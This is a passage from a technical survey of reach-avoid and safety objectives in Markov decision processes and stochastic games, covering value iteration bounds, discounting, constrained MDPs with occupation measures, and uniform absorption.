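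Only the first visit to a failure set matters, so modellers usually make the set absorbing. Making the goal absorbing too does not change the reach-avoid value, but it can raise the safety value, because the process can then no longer fail after reaching the goal.

### Two sinks and a coin

Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) studies a game whose value is a probability of this kind. A token moves along the arrows of a graph. Player I chooses the next arrow at "max" vertices, player II chooses it at "min" vertices, and a fair coin toss determines it at "average" vertices. The graph has two absorbing vertices, the 0-sink and the 1-sink. Player I wins if the token reaches the 1-sink, and loses if it reaches the 0-sink or never reaches either sink.

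Condon proved that deciding which player is more likely to win is in NP ∩ co-NP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Rudich, Rudich and Rue (2024), in *Simple Stochastic Stopping Games*, describe these games as the simplest stochastic games with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

If the token can circulate forever, the equation for the values has more than one solution, as it did when the agent could stay for free. Condon therefore used stopping games, in which the token reaches a sink with probability 1 whatever the players do, and showed how to convert any of her games into one. Auger (2013) sketches the conversion, which replaces every arrow with a chain of coin tosses that sends the token to the 0-sink with a tiny probability. A token that would have circulated forever now ends in the 0-sink, so player I still loses. All other values fall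 slightly or stay the same.

The conversion doesn't preserve the values, but it does preserve whether player I wins with probability above ½. In a game with n vertices, every value is a fraction with a denominator of at most 4^n, so a value above ½ exceeds it by at least 1/(2·4^n). Such a value stays above ½ if the added probability of moving to the 0-sink is small enough. In effect, Condon added Shapley's stopping probability to every move.

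### Sure, almost sure and limit sure

When the players move at the same time, winning "with certainty" can mean several things. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (1998), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, study games in which player I tries to reach a target set and player II tries to prevent it, a special case of Everett's recursive games. They distinguish three degrees of certainty:

- Player I wins surely if she has a strategy that reaches the target on every path.
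- She wins almost surely if she has a strategy that reaches it with probability 1.
- She wins limit-surely if, for every ε > 0, she has a strategy that reaches it with probability above 1 − ε.

Two snowball games show how the three kinds of winning differ. In the first, player I throws a snowball at the left or the right window while player II stands behind one of them. If the snowball misses, they play again. Player II can dodge any fixed sequence of throws forever, so player I cannot win surely. But if player I tosses a coin to choose the window before each throw, she hits with probability ½ every time and wins almost surely, after two rounds on average.

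In the second game, player I hides behind a hill and wants to get home dry, and player II has a single snowball. If player I hides and player II throws, player I gets home dry. If player I runs, she gets home dry if player II waits and gets wet if player II throws. If player I hides and player II waits, they play another round. This is the recursive game that Renault used as an example, with "hide" for Top and "run" for Bottom. Player I can make her probability of getting home dry as close to 1 as she likes but not equal to 1, so she wins limit-surely but not almost surely.

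De Alfaro and colleagues show that player I can bound the number of rounds the game takes when she wins surely, only the expected number when she wins almost surely, and neither when she wins only limit-surely. In the game with the hill, a player who runs with probability 0.01 per round needs 100 rounds on average against an opponent who always waits, and 1,000 if she runs with probability 0.001.

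Limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide in MDPs with finitely many states and in finite turn-based games. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, show that reaching a target is harder with infinitely many states. Even in a turn-based game, player II may be able to choose any whole number n and delay the target by n steps. Player I then reaches it with probability 1, but there is no advance bound on how long this takes. Kiefer and colleagues also construct a game in which player I can win almost surely from every state, but only with unlimited memory. If she remembers only the step number and a finite amount of other information, player II can make her probability of winning arbitrarily small.

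### Random and hostile disturbances

In 2008, Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry brought these probabilities into control theory for systems whose state combines continuous quantities, such as a temperature, with discrete modes, such as "heater on". *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with the more common worst-case analysis, which treats the disturbance as an opponent.

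They illustrate the difference with a number x that becomes 1.01x + 0.01(u + w) at each step. The controller picks u between −1 and 1, and the disturbance w lies between −4 and 4. The goal is to bring x into the interval from −2 to −1 without going below −2. In the worst-case analysis, the problem is a game against a hostile disturbance, which can always overpower the controller, so success is not certain from any starting point outside the goal. If w is instead random, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, the problem is an MDP, and the controller succeeds with high probability from many starting points.

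Control theorists often write safety over N steps as a product. Let c(x) be 0 in the failure set and 1 elsewhere. A path is safe up to time N exactly when c(X_0)·c(X_1)·…·c(X_N) = 1, so the expected product is the probability of safety. Standard learning algorithms add rewards rather than multiply them. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) expresses the problem with additive rewards by making the target and failure sets absorbing and adding the remaining time to the state. If failure is absorbing, a path that has ever failed is still in the failure set at time N, so the last factor c(X_N) equals the whole product. The probability of safety is then the expected value of a single reward, which is 1 if the path is outside the failure set at time N and 0 otherwise.

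### The least and the greatest solution

In states outside the goal and the failure set, the best reach-avoid value satisfies

v(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a)·v(s′),

with v = 1 in the goal and v = 0 in the failure set. The best safety value satisfies the same equation with only the second condition. The equation contains neither a payment nor a discount factor. In a state where the only action is to stay put, it reads v = v, which any number satisfies. The correct value there is 0 for reaching a goal and 1 for staying safe.

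Value iteration finds the correct solution in each case if it starts from the right values. For reaching, it starts with 1 in the goal and 0 everywhere else. After n rounds, the list contains the highest probability of reaching the goal before failure within n steps. This probability can only rise as n grows, and it converges to the reach-avoid value. Any other nonnegative solution w is at least as large as the starting list, and it remains at least as large as the list after every round because raising v never lowers the right-hand side. The reach-avoid value is therefore the smallest nonnegative solution, which Phalakarn, Takisaka and colleagues (2020) call the least fixed point in *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games*.

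For safety, the iteration starts with the value 1 at every state outside the failure set. After n rounds, the list contains the highest probability of avoiding the failure set for n steps from each state. These probabilities cannot increase with n, and by the same argument they never drop below any solution whose values are at most 1. The safety value is therefore the greatest such solution.

Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025) point out in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* that, in a two-player game, one player's value for reaching a set and the other's value for avoiding it add up to 1.

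### Knowing when to stop

Many programs stop value iteration when the values change by less than some small amount in one round. This rule can give badly wrong answers. Suppose a process reaches the goal with probability 0.001 at each step, fails with probability 0.001, and otherwise stays where it is. It is equally likely to end in the goal or in failure, so its value is ½. But value iteration starting from 0 gives 0.001 after one round and about 0.002 after two. A program that stops when the change is below 0.01 stops after the first round and reports 0.001.

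Bounded value iteration adds a second iteration that runs downwards from 1 and gives an upper bound. The user can then tell how accurate the answer is from the gap between the bounds. In this example the gap is 0.998^n after n rounds, so it falls below 0.01 after 2,301 rounds, when the bounds are about 0.495 and 0.505.

It fails if the process can stay forever among states outside the goal and the failure set, because the upper bound then approaches the greatest solution instead of the least one. Grobelna and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of the snowball game in which the ground is slippery. If player I runs while player II waits, she now gets home, falls and gets wet, or stays where she is, with probability ⅓ each. If player II throws while she is hiding, she still gets home safely. The equation for the value is

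v = val [ 0, (1 + v)/3 ; 1, v ],

where the rows are "run" and "hide" and the columns are "throw" and "wait". From below, the iteration gives 0, 0.25, 0.357, 0.413 and so on, with a limit of ½. From above it stays at 1. Every number from ½ to 1 solves the equation, because hiding is then at least as good as running in both columns, and player II replies by waiting. At each of these values hiding seems to preserve player I's chances, although she can never get home if both players keep hiding and waiting.

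An end component is a set of states in which play can continue forever and each state can be reached from every other. In an MDP with a reachability goal, an algorithm can merge each end component into a single state and remove the option of staying there. For games with simultaneous moves, Grobelna and colleagues instead "deflate" the upper bound on the value, lowering it after each iteration in every problematic end component to the best value player I could get by leaving. They report that one earlier rule of this kind produced supposed upper bounds below the true value and that another didn't always converge. Their own bounds converge to the value, although in the worst case the number of iterations grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

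Finding end components takes time. For turn-based games, Phalakarn and colleagues avoid this step by also looking at whole paths to the target. Their method caps a state's upper bound at the bottleneck on its best path, and a state with no path to the target immediately gets an upper bound of 0. In their experiments, the method ranged from about as fast as the earlier one to dozens of times faster.

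### When every policy fails in the end

The safety value cannot rank policies if every action leads to failure with probability at least p > 0 at each step. The process then survives n steps with probability at most (1 − p)^n, so the probability of surviving forever is 0 under every policy. For example, running the machine gently, with a 1% risk of breakdown per step, and running it hard, with a 3% risk, both have a safety value of 0. Shapley's games satisfy this condition, which keeps their total payment finite.

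Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Regularization of Bellman equations for infinite-horizon probabilistic properties*, show that the safety equation is easiest to solve when the probability of surviving forever is 0 from every state. For a process without decisions, the equation has a unique solution exactly in this case. Under their conditions on the process, which may have a continuum of states, the probability is 0 from every state when the safe region is compact and contains no absorbing set.

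If the safe region contains absorbing sets, Tkachev and Abate find the largest one by starting with the whole region and repeatedly removing states from which the process might leave the remaining set. They then set the value to 1 on this set and solve the equation for the other states, where the solution is unique. In a finite MDP, too, the highest probability of avoiding failure equals the highest probability of reaching a state from which some policy can avoid failure with certainty.

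The reach-avoid value can still rank policies if every step carries a risk, because the machine only has to avoid failure until it reaches the goal. Suppose it has to produce 100 units before it breaks down. Running it gently yields 1 unit per step, so it must survive 100 steps, which has probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. Running it hard yields 1.5 units per step, so it needs only 67 steps, but it survives them with probability 0.97^67 ≈ 0.13.

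### Four ways to compare doomed policies

If there is no natural goal, there are at least four other ways to compare policies that are certain to fail eventually. Suppose the owner of a machine can leave it alone, repair it or rebuild it. If she leaves it alone, it has a 1% chance of failing at each step. Repairing it has a 50% chance of breaking it in the first step, but if it survives, the chance of failure falls to 0.2% per step. Rebuilding it has a 95% chance of breaking it in the first step, and otherwise reduces the chance of failure to 0.1% per step.

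| Plan | Probability of surviving 50 steps | Expected time to failure | Discounted lifetime, γ = 0.99 | Long-run survival probability per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.605 | 100 | 50.3 | 0.990 |
| Repair | 0.453 | 251 | 42.3 | 0.998 |
| Rebuild | 0.048 | 51 | 5.5 | 0.999 |

All three plans have a safety value of 0, and each of them is best by at least one of the other measures.

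A finite horizon replaces "never fails" with "does not fail within N steps". The best action can depend on N, which the owner has to choose. For N = 500, repairing is best, with a survival probability of 0.18 compared with 0.007 for leaving the machine alone. The best action may also depend on the time left, which is why Hoshino and Nakahira add it to the state. Anything after the horizon is ignored, so a driver who will go over a cliff in two minutes counts as safe if the horizon is one minute.

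The expected time to failure needs no such parameter, but a few very long lifetimes can dominate it. The repair has the highest expected time to failure even though it destroys half of the machines immediately.

The discounted lifetime is (1 − E[γ^T])/(1 − γ), so maximising it means minimising E[γ^T], a measure of risk that gives less weight to later failures. As γ approaches 1, the discounted lifetime approaches the expected lifetime. For γ = 0.999, the repair is the better choice, with a discounted lifetime of 168 compared with 91 for leaving the machine alone.

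The rate of decay is the limit of P(T > n)^(1/n) as n grows. For a finite chain in which every transient state can be reached from every other, it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix Q. It measures the durability of machines that survive a long time, regardless of how many do. Rebuilding is best by this measure even though it destroys 95% of machines in the first step, and would still be best if it destroyed 99.99%.

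### Discounting errs in opposite directions

Discounting is often the most convenient of these methods because it makes the equation a contraction with a unique solution, but that solution is no longer a probability. In a reach-avoid problem, a success at time T counts as γ^T instead of 1, so the discounted value is at most the true probability. In a safety problem, a failure at time T also counts as γ^T, so the discounted value understates the risk.

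Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, make use of the first error. The discounted value is a lower bound on the probability of success, so a policy whose discounted value is at least 0.9 succeeds with probability at least 0.9. But the bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to reach the goal in 200 steps has a discounted value of only 0.13. Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the average of γ^T over successful paths and divide the discounted value by it. The result is closer to the true probability but is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

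The error is more dangerous in safety problems. With γ = 0.97, a process that is certain to fail at step 100 has a discounted risk of about 0.048, so it would pass a test that requires 95% safety. In *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, Omidi, Begum and colleagues found an error in the same direction when they simulated an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor balances on its end. Random pushes disturb the rod, and the controller has to keep its angle and angular velocity within fixed limits. The pushes are bounded and weaker than the motor, so from some states the controller can do this forever with probability 1.

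Omidi and colleagues computed this set of safe states on a 201 × 201 grid and compared it with the sets from an older method, which scores a path by its lowest discounted reward. The older method came closest to the correct set without discounting. Its set was slightly too large with discount factors of about 0.99 and 0.98 per step, and the excess was greater with 0.97. From every wrongly included state, all policies have a positive probability of eventually breaking the limits.

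### Learning only from failures

Without a discount factor, the problem of multiple solutions returns, which is particularly awkward for a program that learns the safety value from experience. Fontanari and colleagues tested this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that random disturbances can knock over. They trained a neural network to estimate the probability of not falling under a fixed policy. The training target was 0 when the robot had fallen and the network's own estimate for the next state in all other cases.

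The network learned to label every state as unsafe, so it detected all the dangerous states but also rejected all the safe ones. Fontanari and colleagues checked its labels by simulating many runs from each test state, with a 99% success rate as the threshold for "safe". About 75% of the states were unsafe and 24% were safe, and the simulations were inconclusive for the rest.

The only fixed target in training was 0, and a value of 0 in every state satisfies the equation. The correct safety value is the greatest solution, which value iteration finds by starting from 1. The network's estimates did not start at 1, and every recorded fall lowered them. For a robot that a disturbance can topple at any time, 0 may be the correct probability of never falling, but that does not help predict whether it will stay upright for the next 500 steps. An earlier method, SQRL, handles this with a finite horizon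 and a discount factor, so it estimates a discounted risk instead of a probability.

Fontanari and colleagues instead added a target set. In their main experiment, the Hopper robot has to pass the 50-metre mark without falling, and the network's training target is 1 once it does. If the robot is certain to eventually fall or reach the mark, the fixed values for these two outcomes determine a unique solution, the reach-avoid probability. The network then labelled almost none of the truly successful states as failures.

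They also used the estimates to decide when to switch from a fast but risky policy to a more cautious one. At the noise level used in training, switching whenever the estimated probability of success fell below 0.99 raised the average number of successful runs from 90.8 to 97.2 out of 100. The success rate stayed below 99%, probably because the fast policy led the robot into states that were rare in the training data.

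### Probabilities as average rewards

Omidi and colleagues obtain an undiscounted value in another way, by proving that if the goal and the failure set are both absorbing, the reach-avoid and safety values of any policy equal average rewards.

For the reach-avoid value, let the reward be 1 at every step the process spends in the goal and 0 elsewhere. The process cannot leave the goal, so it is there at time k exactly when T_goal ≤ k, and the expected reward at time k is P(T_goal ≤ k). This probability rises towards P(T_goal < ∞) as k grows. The running average of a convergent sequence has the same limit as the sequence, so the average reward is also P(T_goal < ∞). The process cannot leave the failure set either, so it can reach the goal only if it has not already failed, and the average reward equals P(T_goal < T_fail).

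For safety, the reward is 1 at every step outside the failure set. The expected reward at time k is then P(T_fail > k), which decreases to P(T_fail = ∞) as k grows. The running average of the expected rewards decreases to the same limit.

For example, the failing machine's average value of 0 was its probability of never failing. The average criterion and the safety value are the same number, and that number does not depend on how long such a machine lasts.

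Because of this identity, the established theory of average rewards applies to the safety value. For instance, the theory implies that in a finite MDP a single stationary policy maximises the safety value from every starting state. This no longer holds when the objective is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal subject to a required level of safety.

### A lottery at the start

Omidi and colleagues show this with an example that has a start state, a goal state and a failure state. At the start, the decision maker can wait, which changes nothing, or try to reach the goal. An attempt leaves her at the start with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it leads to failure with probability β and to the goal with probability 1 − β. With β = 0.2, each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.08 and fails with probability 0.02. She wants to maximize her probability of reaching the goal, but her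 probability of never failing must be at least 0.84.

Under a stationary policy, she tries with the same probability x at every step. If x is positive, she eventually leaves the start with probability 1 and fails with probability 0.02/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.2. Her safety is then 0.8, which is too low. A smaller x only delays the outcome. The only stationary policy that meets the requirement is to wait forever, which reaches the goal with probability 0.

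Suppose she now chooses a plan at random at the start. With probability 0.8 she tries at every step, and with probability 0.2 she waits forever. She reaches the goal with probability 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 and fails with probability 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, so her safety is exactly 0.84. No policy that meets the requirement does better.

She doesn't have to remember the ticket if she can keep track of the time. At time t, an observer who sees her still at the start would conclude that she had drawn a "try" ticket with probability

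0.8·0.9^t / (0.8·0.9^t + 0.2).

If she tries with this probability at each step, she has the same chances of success and failure. The probability starts at 0.8 and falls to about 0.58 after 10 steps and 0.02 after 50. It falls fast enough that she has a positive chance of never leaving the start, which is impossible with any constant positive probability.

The difference in the probability of reaching the goal between the best policy and the best stationary policy can be almost 1. With β = 0.01 and a required safety of 0.9901, the lottery reaches the goal with probability about 0.98, while every stationary policy that is safe enough reaches it with probability 0.

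The lottery meets the safety requirement only before the draw. Someone who draws "try" faces a 20% risk of failure, more than the 16% allowed. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the requirement is for. A company that sends out a thousand robots may care only about the total number of failures, but someone riding in one may want the limit to hold after the draw too.

### From the example to a river

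For larger problems, Omidi and colleagues solve a linear program whose variables include the long-run share of time the process spends on each state-action pair. They construct two stationary policies from the solution. The decision maker starts with one of them and switches permanently to the other at a random time, with a probability that depends on the current state. In an example with six states and a required safety of 0.85, the first policy reaches the goal with probability 0.59 but has a safety of only 0.81. The second has a safety of 0.96 but reaches the goal with probability 0.38. Switching from the first to the second reaches the goal with probability 0.54 and meets the safety requirement exactly.

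They also tested the method on a simulated ship that has to reach a port while a random wind blows it about. Hitting the river bank or an island counts as failure. The ship can anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water, which is safe but means it never arrives. The table shows how the outcome depends on the required safety.

| Required safety | Reaches the port | Anchors for good | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
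| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

In the last row, the requirement has no effect because the policy with the best chance of reaching the port already has a safety of 0.669.

Omidi and colleagues compared the switching policy with a stationary policy constructed from the same solution, following Ávila and Junca. At three of the twelve safety levels they tested, the two policies were equally good. At the other nine, switching raised the probability of reaching the port by between 0.27% and 15.96%. The largest gain was from 0.138 to 0.160, at a required safety of 0.9322. These gains are over one stationary policy, and another might come closer. The safety guarantee applies only to the simulated model, which divides the river into a grid and estimates the effect of each action from 100 random samples of the wind.

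## Expected time before absorption (from 1999)

The linear program for the ship used long-run shares of time. If every policy ends the process within a finite expected time, these shares are all 0 outside the absorbing set. It is then more useful to count expected visits before absorption. This approach suits problems in which a decision maker maximises one total while keeping other totals within limits, and Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard reference for it.

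### What "every policy" includes

An MDP is absorbing if the expected time to absorption, E_π[T], is finite under every policy π, including policies that randomise or use the whole history. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *On the continuity of the projection mapping*, note that Altman's slightly different definition used the time until the first return to a target state, which did not have to be absorbing.

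The blackmailer, for whom a demand of u ends the process with probability u², shows why the word "every" matters. All his stationary policies are proper. But if he demands 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the process goes on forever with probability

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

His expected time is then infinite, so the model is not absorbing.

In an absorbing model, a single finite bound holds for the expected times of all policies. If there were no such bound, then for every n some policy would have an expected time of at least 2^n. A decision maker could draw n with probability 2^−n and follow that policy. Her expected time would be at least 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞, which the definition rules out.

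The definition also depends on the starting distribution, η. Piunovskiy and Zhang give an example without decisions in which the process ends with probability 2^−x per step in state x and otherwise stays there. Starting from a fixed state x, it lasts 2^x steps on average. But if the starting state x = 1, 2, 3, … is drawn with probability (2/5)(3/5)^(x−1), the expected time is the sum of (4/5)(6/5)^(x−1) over all x, which is infinite.

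### Counting visits instead of comparing policies

The occupation measure of a policy π gives the expected number of visits to each state-action pair before absorption:

μ_π(s, a) = Σ_t P_π(X_t = s, A_t = a, T > t),

where A_t is the action at time t. Its total mass is E_π[T], because adding it up over all pairs gives Σ_t P_π(T > t). The expected total of any bounded reward r is the sum of r(s, a)·μ_π(s, a). (With a continuum of states, integrals replace the sums.)

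Every visit to a non-absorbing state s′ is either the start of the process or the result of a move from some other visit. Taking expectations gives the flow equations:

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = η(s′) + Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a)·p(s′ | s, a).

An occupation measure μ also defines a stationary policy, which picks action a in state s with probability μ(s, a)/Σ_b μ(s, b). Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved in 2023, for very general state spaces, that this policy also has occupation measure μ, however complicated the policy that produced μ was. Stationary policies can therefore achieve every combination of expected totals that any policy can.

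The proof uses the definition's requirement that the expected time before absorption be finite under every policy. Suppose the new policy could go on forever from states that the original policy visits with positive probability. A decision maker could then follow the original policy to those states and switch to the new one, and her expected time would be infinite, which contradicts the definition.

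### A machine with a repair budget

The objective, the flow equations and any limit on another expected total are linear in μ, so a constrained problem is a linear program in the variables μ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Suppose a machine starts in good condition and earns 1 for each step it runs. A good machine becomes worn with probability 0.1 per step, and a worn machine that keeps running fails with probability 0.1 per step. When the machine is worn, the owner can instead spend a step repairing it, which earns nothing. The repair makes the machine good again with probability 0.8 and destroys it with probability 0.2. The owner can make at most two repairs per machine on average.

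Let g be the expected number of steps in good condition, x the expected number of steps running while worn, and y the expected number of repairs. The flow equations are

g = 1 + 0.9g + 0.8y for the good state, and
x + y = 0.1g + 0.9x for the worn state.

They give g = 10 + 8y and x = 10 − 2y, so y must lie between 0 and 5. Expected earnings are g + x = 20 + 6y. Each repair adds 6, so the best choice within her budget is y = 2.

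| Policy when worn | Good steps | Worn steps, running | Repairs | Expected time | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always repair | 50 | 0 | 5 | 55 | 50 |
| Repair with probability ¼ | 26 | 6 | 2 | 34 | 32 |

The probability in the last row is y/(x + y) = 2/8. No deterministic stationary policy does as well within the budget, because always repairing exceeds it and never repairing earns only 20.

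### Solutions that no policy produces

For this machine, every nonnegative solution of the flow equations is the occupation measure of some policy. This is no longer true if we add a display machine that runs forever in a showroom and that the owner can never obtain. The model is still absorbing from her starting state, but the flow equation for the display machine only sets its number of visits equal to itself, so any number satisfies it. If the display machine also earns 1 per step, the linear program has no finite maximum.

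Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau call such false solutions phantom measures. They prove that every solution of the flow equations is the sum of an occupation measure and a circulation that sustains itself without inflow from the initial distribution. The process never visits the states in such a circulation under any policy. If there are countably many states, deleting all unreachable states therefore removes the phantom measures. For a continuum of states, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau give a corresponding condition that compares μ with a reference distribution over the reachable states.

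Discounting removes this problem. The equation for the display machine becomes μ = γμ, and its only solution is 0.

### Bounded expected times with long tails

Eugene Feinberg and Alexey Piunovskiy introduced a stronger condition in 2019. An absorbing model is uniformly absorbing if

sup over π of Σ_{t≥n} P_π(T > t) → 0 as n → ∞.

The sum is the expected number of steps that remain after step n, counting 0 if the process has already ended. Under each policy π, it goes to 0 as n grows because E_π[T] is finite. The new condition requires this convergence to be uniform over all policies.

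The following model is absorbing but not uniformly absorbing. An investor picks a positive whole number n. After one step, with probability 1/n, she enters a project that lasts n more steps; otherwise the process ends. Her expected time before absorption is 1 + n·(1/n) = 2 for every n. But for any cut-off N ≥ 1, choosing n ≥ N leaves an expected (n + 1 − N)/n steps after step N, which is close to 1 when n is much larger than N. For example, it is 0.99 when N = 100 and n = 10,000.

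Feinberg and Piunovskiy obtained the same effect with only two actions. On level i, a player can either start a chain of 2^i steps or try to move up one level, which succeeds with probability ½ and otherwise ends the process. A player who plans to move up n times before starting a chain reaches level n with probability 2^−n, so the chain contributes 2^n·2^−n = 1 expected step for every n.

Such examples need infinitely many states. Suppose the expected time before absorption is at most K from every state the process can reach, under every policy. By Markov's inequality, the process then survives any block of 2K steps with probability at most ½, so its survival probability falls geometrically at a rate that does not depend on the policy. Every absorbing model with finitely many states has such a bound K and is therefore uniformly absorbing. Discounted models are also uniformly absorbing, because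 the expected time after step n is at most γ^n/(1 − γ).

### What goes wrong in the limit

If the investor also has an option ∞ that ends the process after the first step, expected time is not a continuous function of the policy. Over any fixed number of steps, choosing a very large n is almost the same as choosing ∞, because the project starts with probability only 1/n. But the expected time is 2 for every finite n and 1 for ∞.

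The set of occupation measures is not compact either. If it were, every sequence of occupation measures would have a subsequence converging to the occupation measure of some policy. Under choice n, the investor visits the starting state once and each of the n project states 1/n times on average. As n grows, the expected visits to any one project state go to 0, so only the occupation measure of ∞ could be the limit. But its total mass is 1, while the measure for each finite n has total mass 2.

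There may then be no optimal policy. If each step of project n earns 1 − 1/n, choice n has an expected total of 1 − 1/n, and choice ∞ earns nothing. The investor can bring her expected total as close to 1 as she likes but cannot reach it.

Piunovskiy and Zhang show that all this can happen with two actions per state. Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, and someone starts in state 1 and earns 1 per step until the process ends. If she settles in state x, the process ends with probability 2^−x per step. If she moves on, it ends with probability ½, and otherwise she reaches state x + 1.

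| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Settle on rung 1 | 2 |
| Climb to rung 2, then settle | 3 |
| Climb to rung 3, then settle | 3.5 |
| Climb to rung 11, then settle | 3.998 |
| Climb forever | 2 |

Settling on rung x is worth 2^x from then on, and climbing one more rung before settling is worth 1 + ½·2^(x+1) = 1 + 2^x. Climbing one more rung is therefore always better, but climbing forever is no better than settling at once. Policies can achieve totals arbitrarily close to 4, but none reaches it.

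The optimal value on rung x is m(x) = 2 + 2^x, and climbing attains the maximum in the Bellman equation on every rung, so the problem cannot be detected from the equation. The arguments for Shapley's games and for proper policies relied on the expected value of the state reached after t steps going to 0. For a person who keeps climbing, that expected value is 2^−t·(2 + 2^(t+1)), which tends to 2. This limit is the difference between 4 and the total she receives.

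Piunovskiy and Zhang describe a test based on this remainder for models with countably many states. The test requires a function m ≥ 1 that satisfies m(s) ≥ 1 + Σ p(s′ | s, a)·m(s′) for every state s and action a, where the sum excludes the cemetery state. If the remainder also vanishes under every deterministic stationary policy, and some continuity conditions hold, the model is uniformly absorbing from each starting state.

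### Equivalent conditions

The ladder example disproved a claim, published by Feinberg and Uriel Rothblum in 2012, that occupation measures form a compact set in every absorbing model that satisfies the usual continuity conditions. Piunovskiy and Zhang traced the error to the assumption that occupation measures depend continuously on the probability distribution over histories that the policy generates. They proved that this continuity holds exactly when the model is uniformly absorbing, so adding that requirement repairs the argument.

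The usual conditions come in two versions, which Zhang and Zheng (2024) set out in *Further remarks on absorbing Markov decision processes*. Both require a compact set of actions:

- Condition (S) requires that, from each state, the expected value of any bounded measurable function of the next state varies continuously with the action.
- Condition (W) requires this only for continuous functions of the next state, but the expected value must vary continuously with the state and the action together.

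Neither condition implies the other. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau showed in 2023 that, under (S), the set of occupation measures is compact if and only if the model is uniformly absorbing. They defined convergence using test functions that need to be continuous only in the action. This is more demanding than ordinary weak convergence, which uses only functions continuous in both state and action. Piunovskiy and Zhang left open whether compactness in the ordinary weak sense also implies uniform absorption.

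Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2024) answered yes in *A note on weak compactness of occupation measures*. They also relaxed the assumption that the cemetery state is isolated, meaning that no sequence of other states converges to it. That assumption excludes natural models, such as one of a gambler whose fortune can be any nonnegative number, because positive fortunes can converge to 0, where the gambler is ruined. Uniform absorption, weak compactness and continuity are equivalent under (S) for any absorbing set. Zhang and Zheng add that, from a fixed starting state, a sequence of occupation measures converges to an occupation measure in one sense exactly when it does in the other under (S), but that this can fail under (W).

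### How much randomness is necessary

The owner with the repair budget randomised every time her machine was worn. She could instead randomise once, when she buys the machine, and always repair it with probability 0.4 or never repair it with probability 0.6. The expected visits are then 0.4·(50, 0, 5) + 0.6·(10, 10, 0) = (26, 6, 2), the same as before. However, the share of machines that never get a repair rises from about 23% to 60%.

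Two papers from late 2025 establish how much randomisation such problems need in general. Suppose there are d bounded reward functions, so every policy produces a list of d expected totals. For the owner, d = 2, with one total for earnings and one for repairs. Both papers assume only that the model is uniformly absorbing and meets technical measurability conditions. The transition probabilities need not be continuous.

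In October 2025, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* that every policy has the same d totals as some "chattering" stationary policy of order d + 1. Such a policy uses at most d + 1 deterministic stationary policies and, in each state, randomises among the actions they prescribe, with probabilities that may depend on the state. Repairing with probability ¼ is an example that uses two deterministic policies.

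In December, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved that, for any policy, a single random choice at the start among at most d + 1 deterministic stationary policies can give the same d totals.

This follows because the occupation measures form a convex set. Its extreme points, those that are not averages of two other points in the set, are exactly the occupation measures of deterministic stationary policies. For the owner, the set is the line segment from (10, 10, 0) to (50, 0, 5). Fixing the d totals imposes d linear equations, and every extreme point of the subset that satisfies them is a mixture of at most d + 1 extreme points of the original set. Uniform absorption ensures compactness, which guarantees that the subset has an extreme point.

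With d = 1, the value of any policy is thus an average of the values of at most two deterministic stationary policies, so at least one of these does at least as well as the original policy. Without continuity, a best policy may still not exist.

The December paper also gives the smallest number of deterministic policies that a mixture needs. For each occupation measure with the required totals, count the independent changes that preserve the flow equations and use no new state-action pairs. The number of policies needed is one more than the lowest of these counts. For the owner, every permitted change is a multiple of (8, −2, 1), so the count is 1 and she needs two policies.

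The October paper proves that deterministic stationary policies alone can match all d totals if the model is also atomless. On the real line, for instance, atomless means that no single state outside the absorbing set has positive probability, either at the start or after any move. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had proved the result in 2019 for Borel spaces, which include most state spaces in applications, and Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extended it to arbitrary measurable spaces. To prove this, they divide the states where a policy randomises into two parts with equal effects on all d totals, which is always possible without atoms. Shifting the policy's probabilities in opposite directions on the two parts leaves the totals unchanged, so a policy that randomises cannot be an extreme point of the cut.

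For example, suppose the machine has a sensor that shows a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at every step, including the first. If this reading is part of the state, the owner can repair a worn machine exactly when the reading is below ¼. This rule is deterministic, but it gives the same 26 good steps, 6 worn steps and 2 repairs on average.

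## Goals that may never be reached (from 2012)

If no policy is certain to reach the goal, we can still rank policies by their probability of success, but this ignores their costs. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, look for ways to account for both. They call a state a dead end if no policy has any chance of reaching the goal from it.

Dead ends cause little difficulty if the starting state is known and some policy is certain to avoid them from there, because their infinite cost rules out the policies that risk reaching them. But if every step before the goal has a positive cost and no policy is certain to avoid dead ends, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to compare policies.

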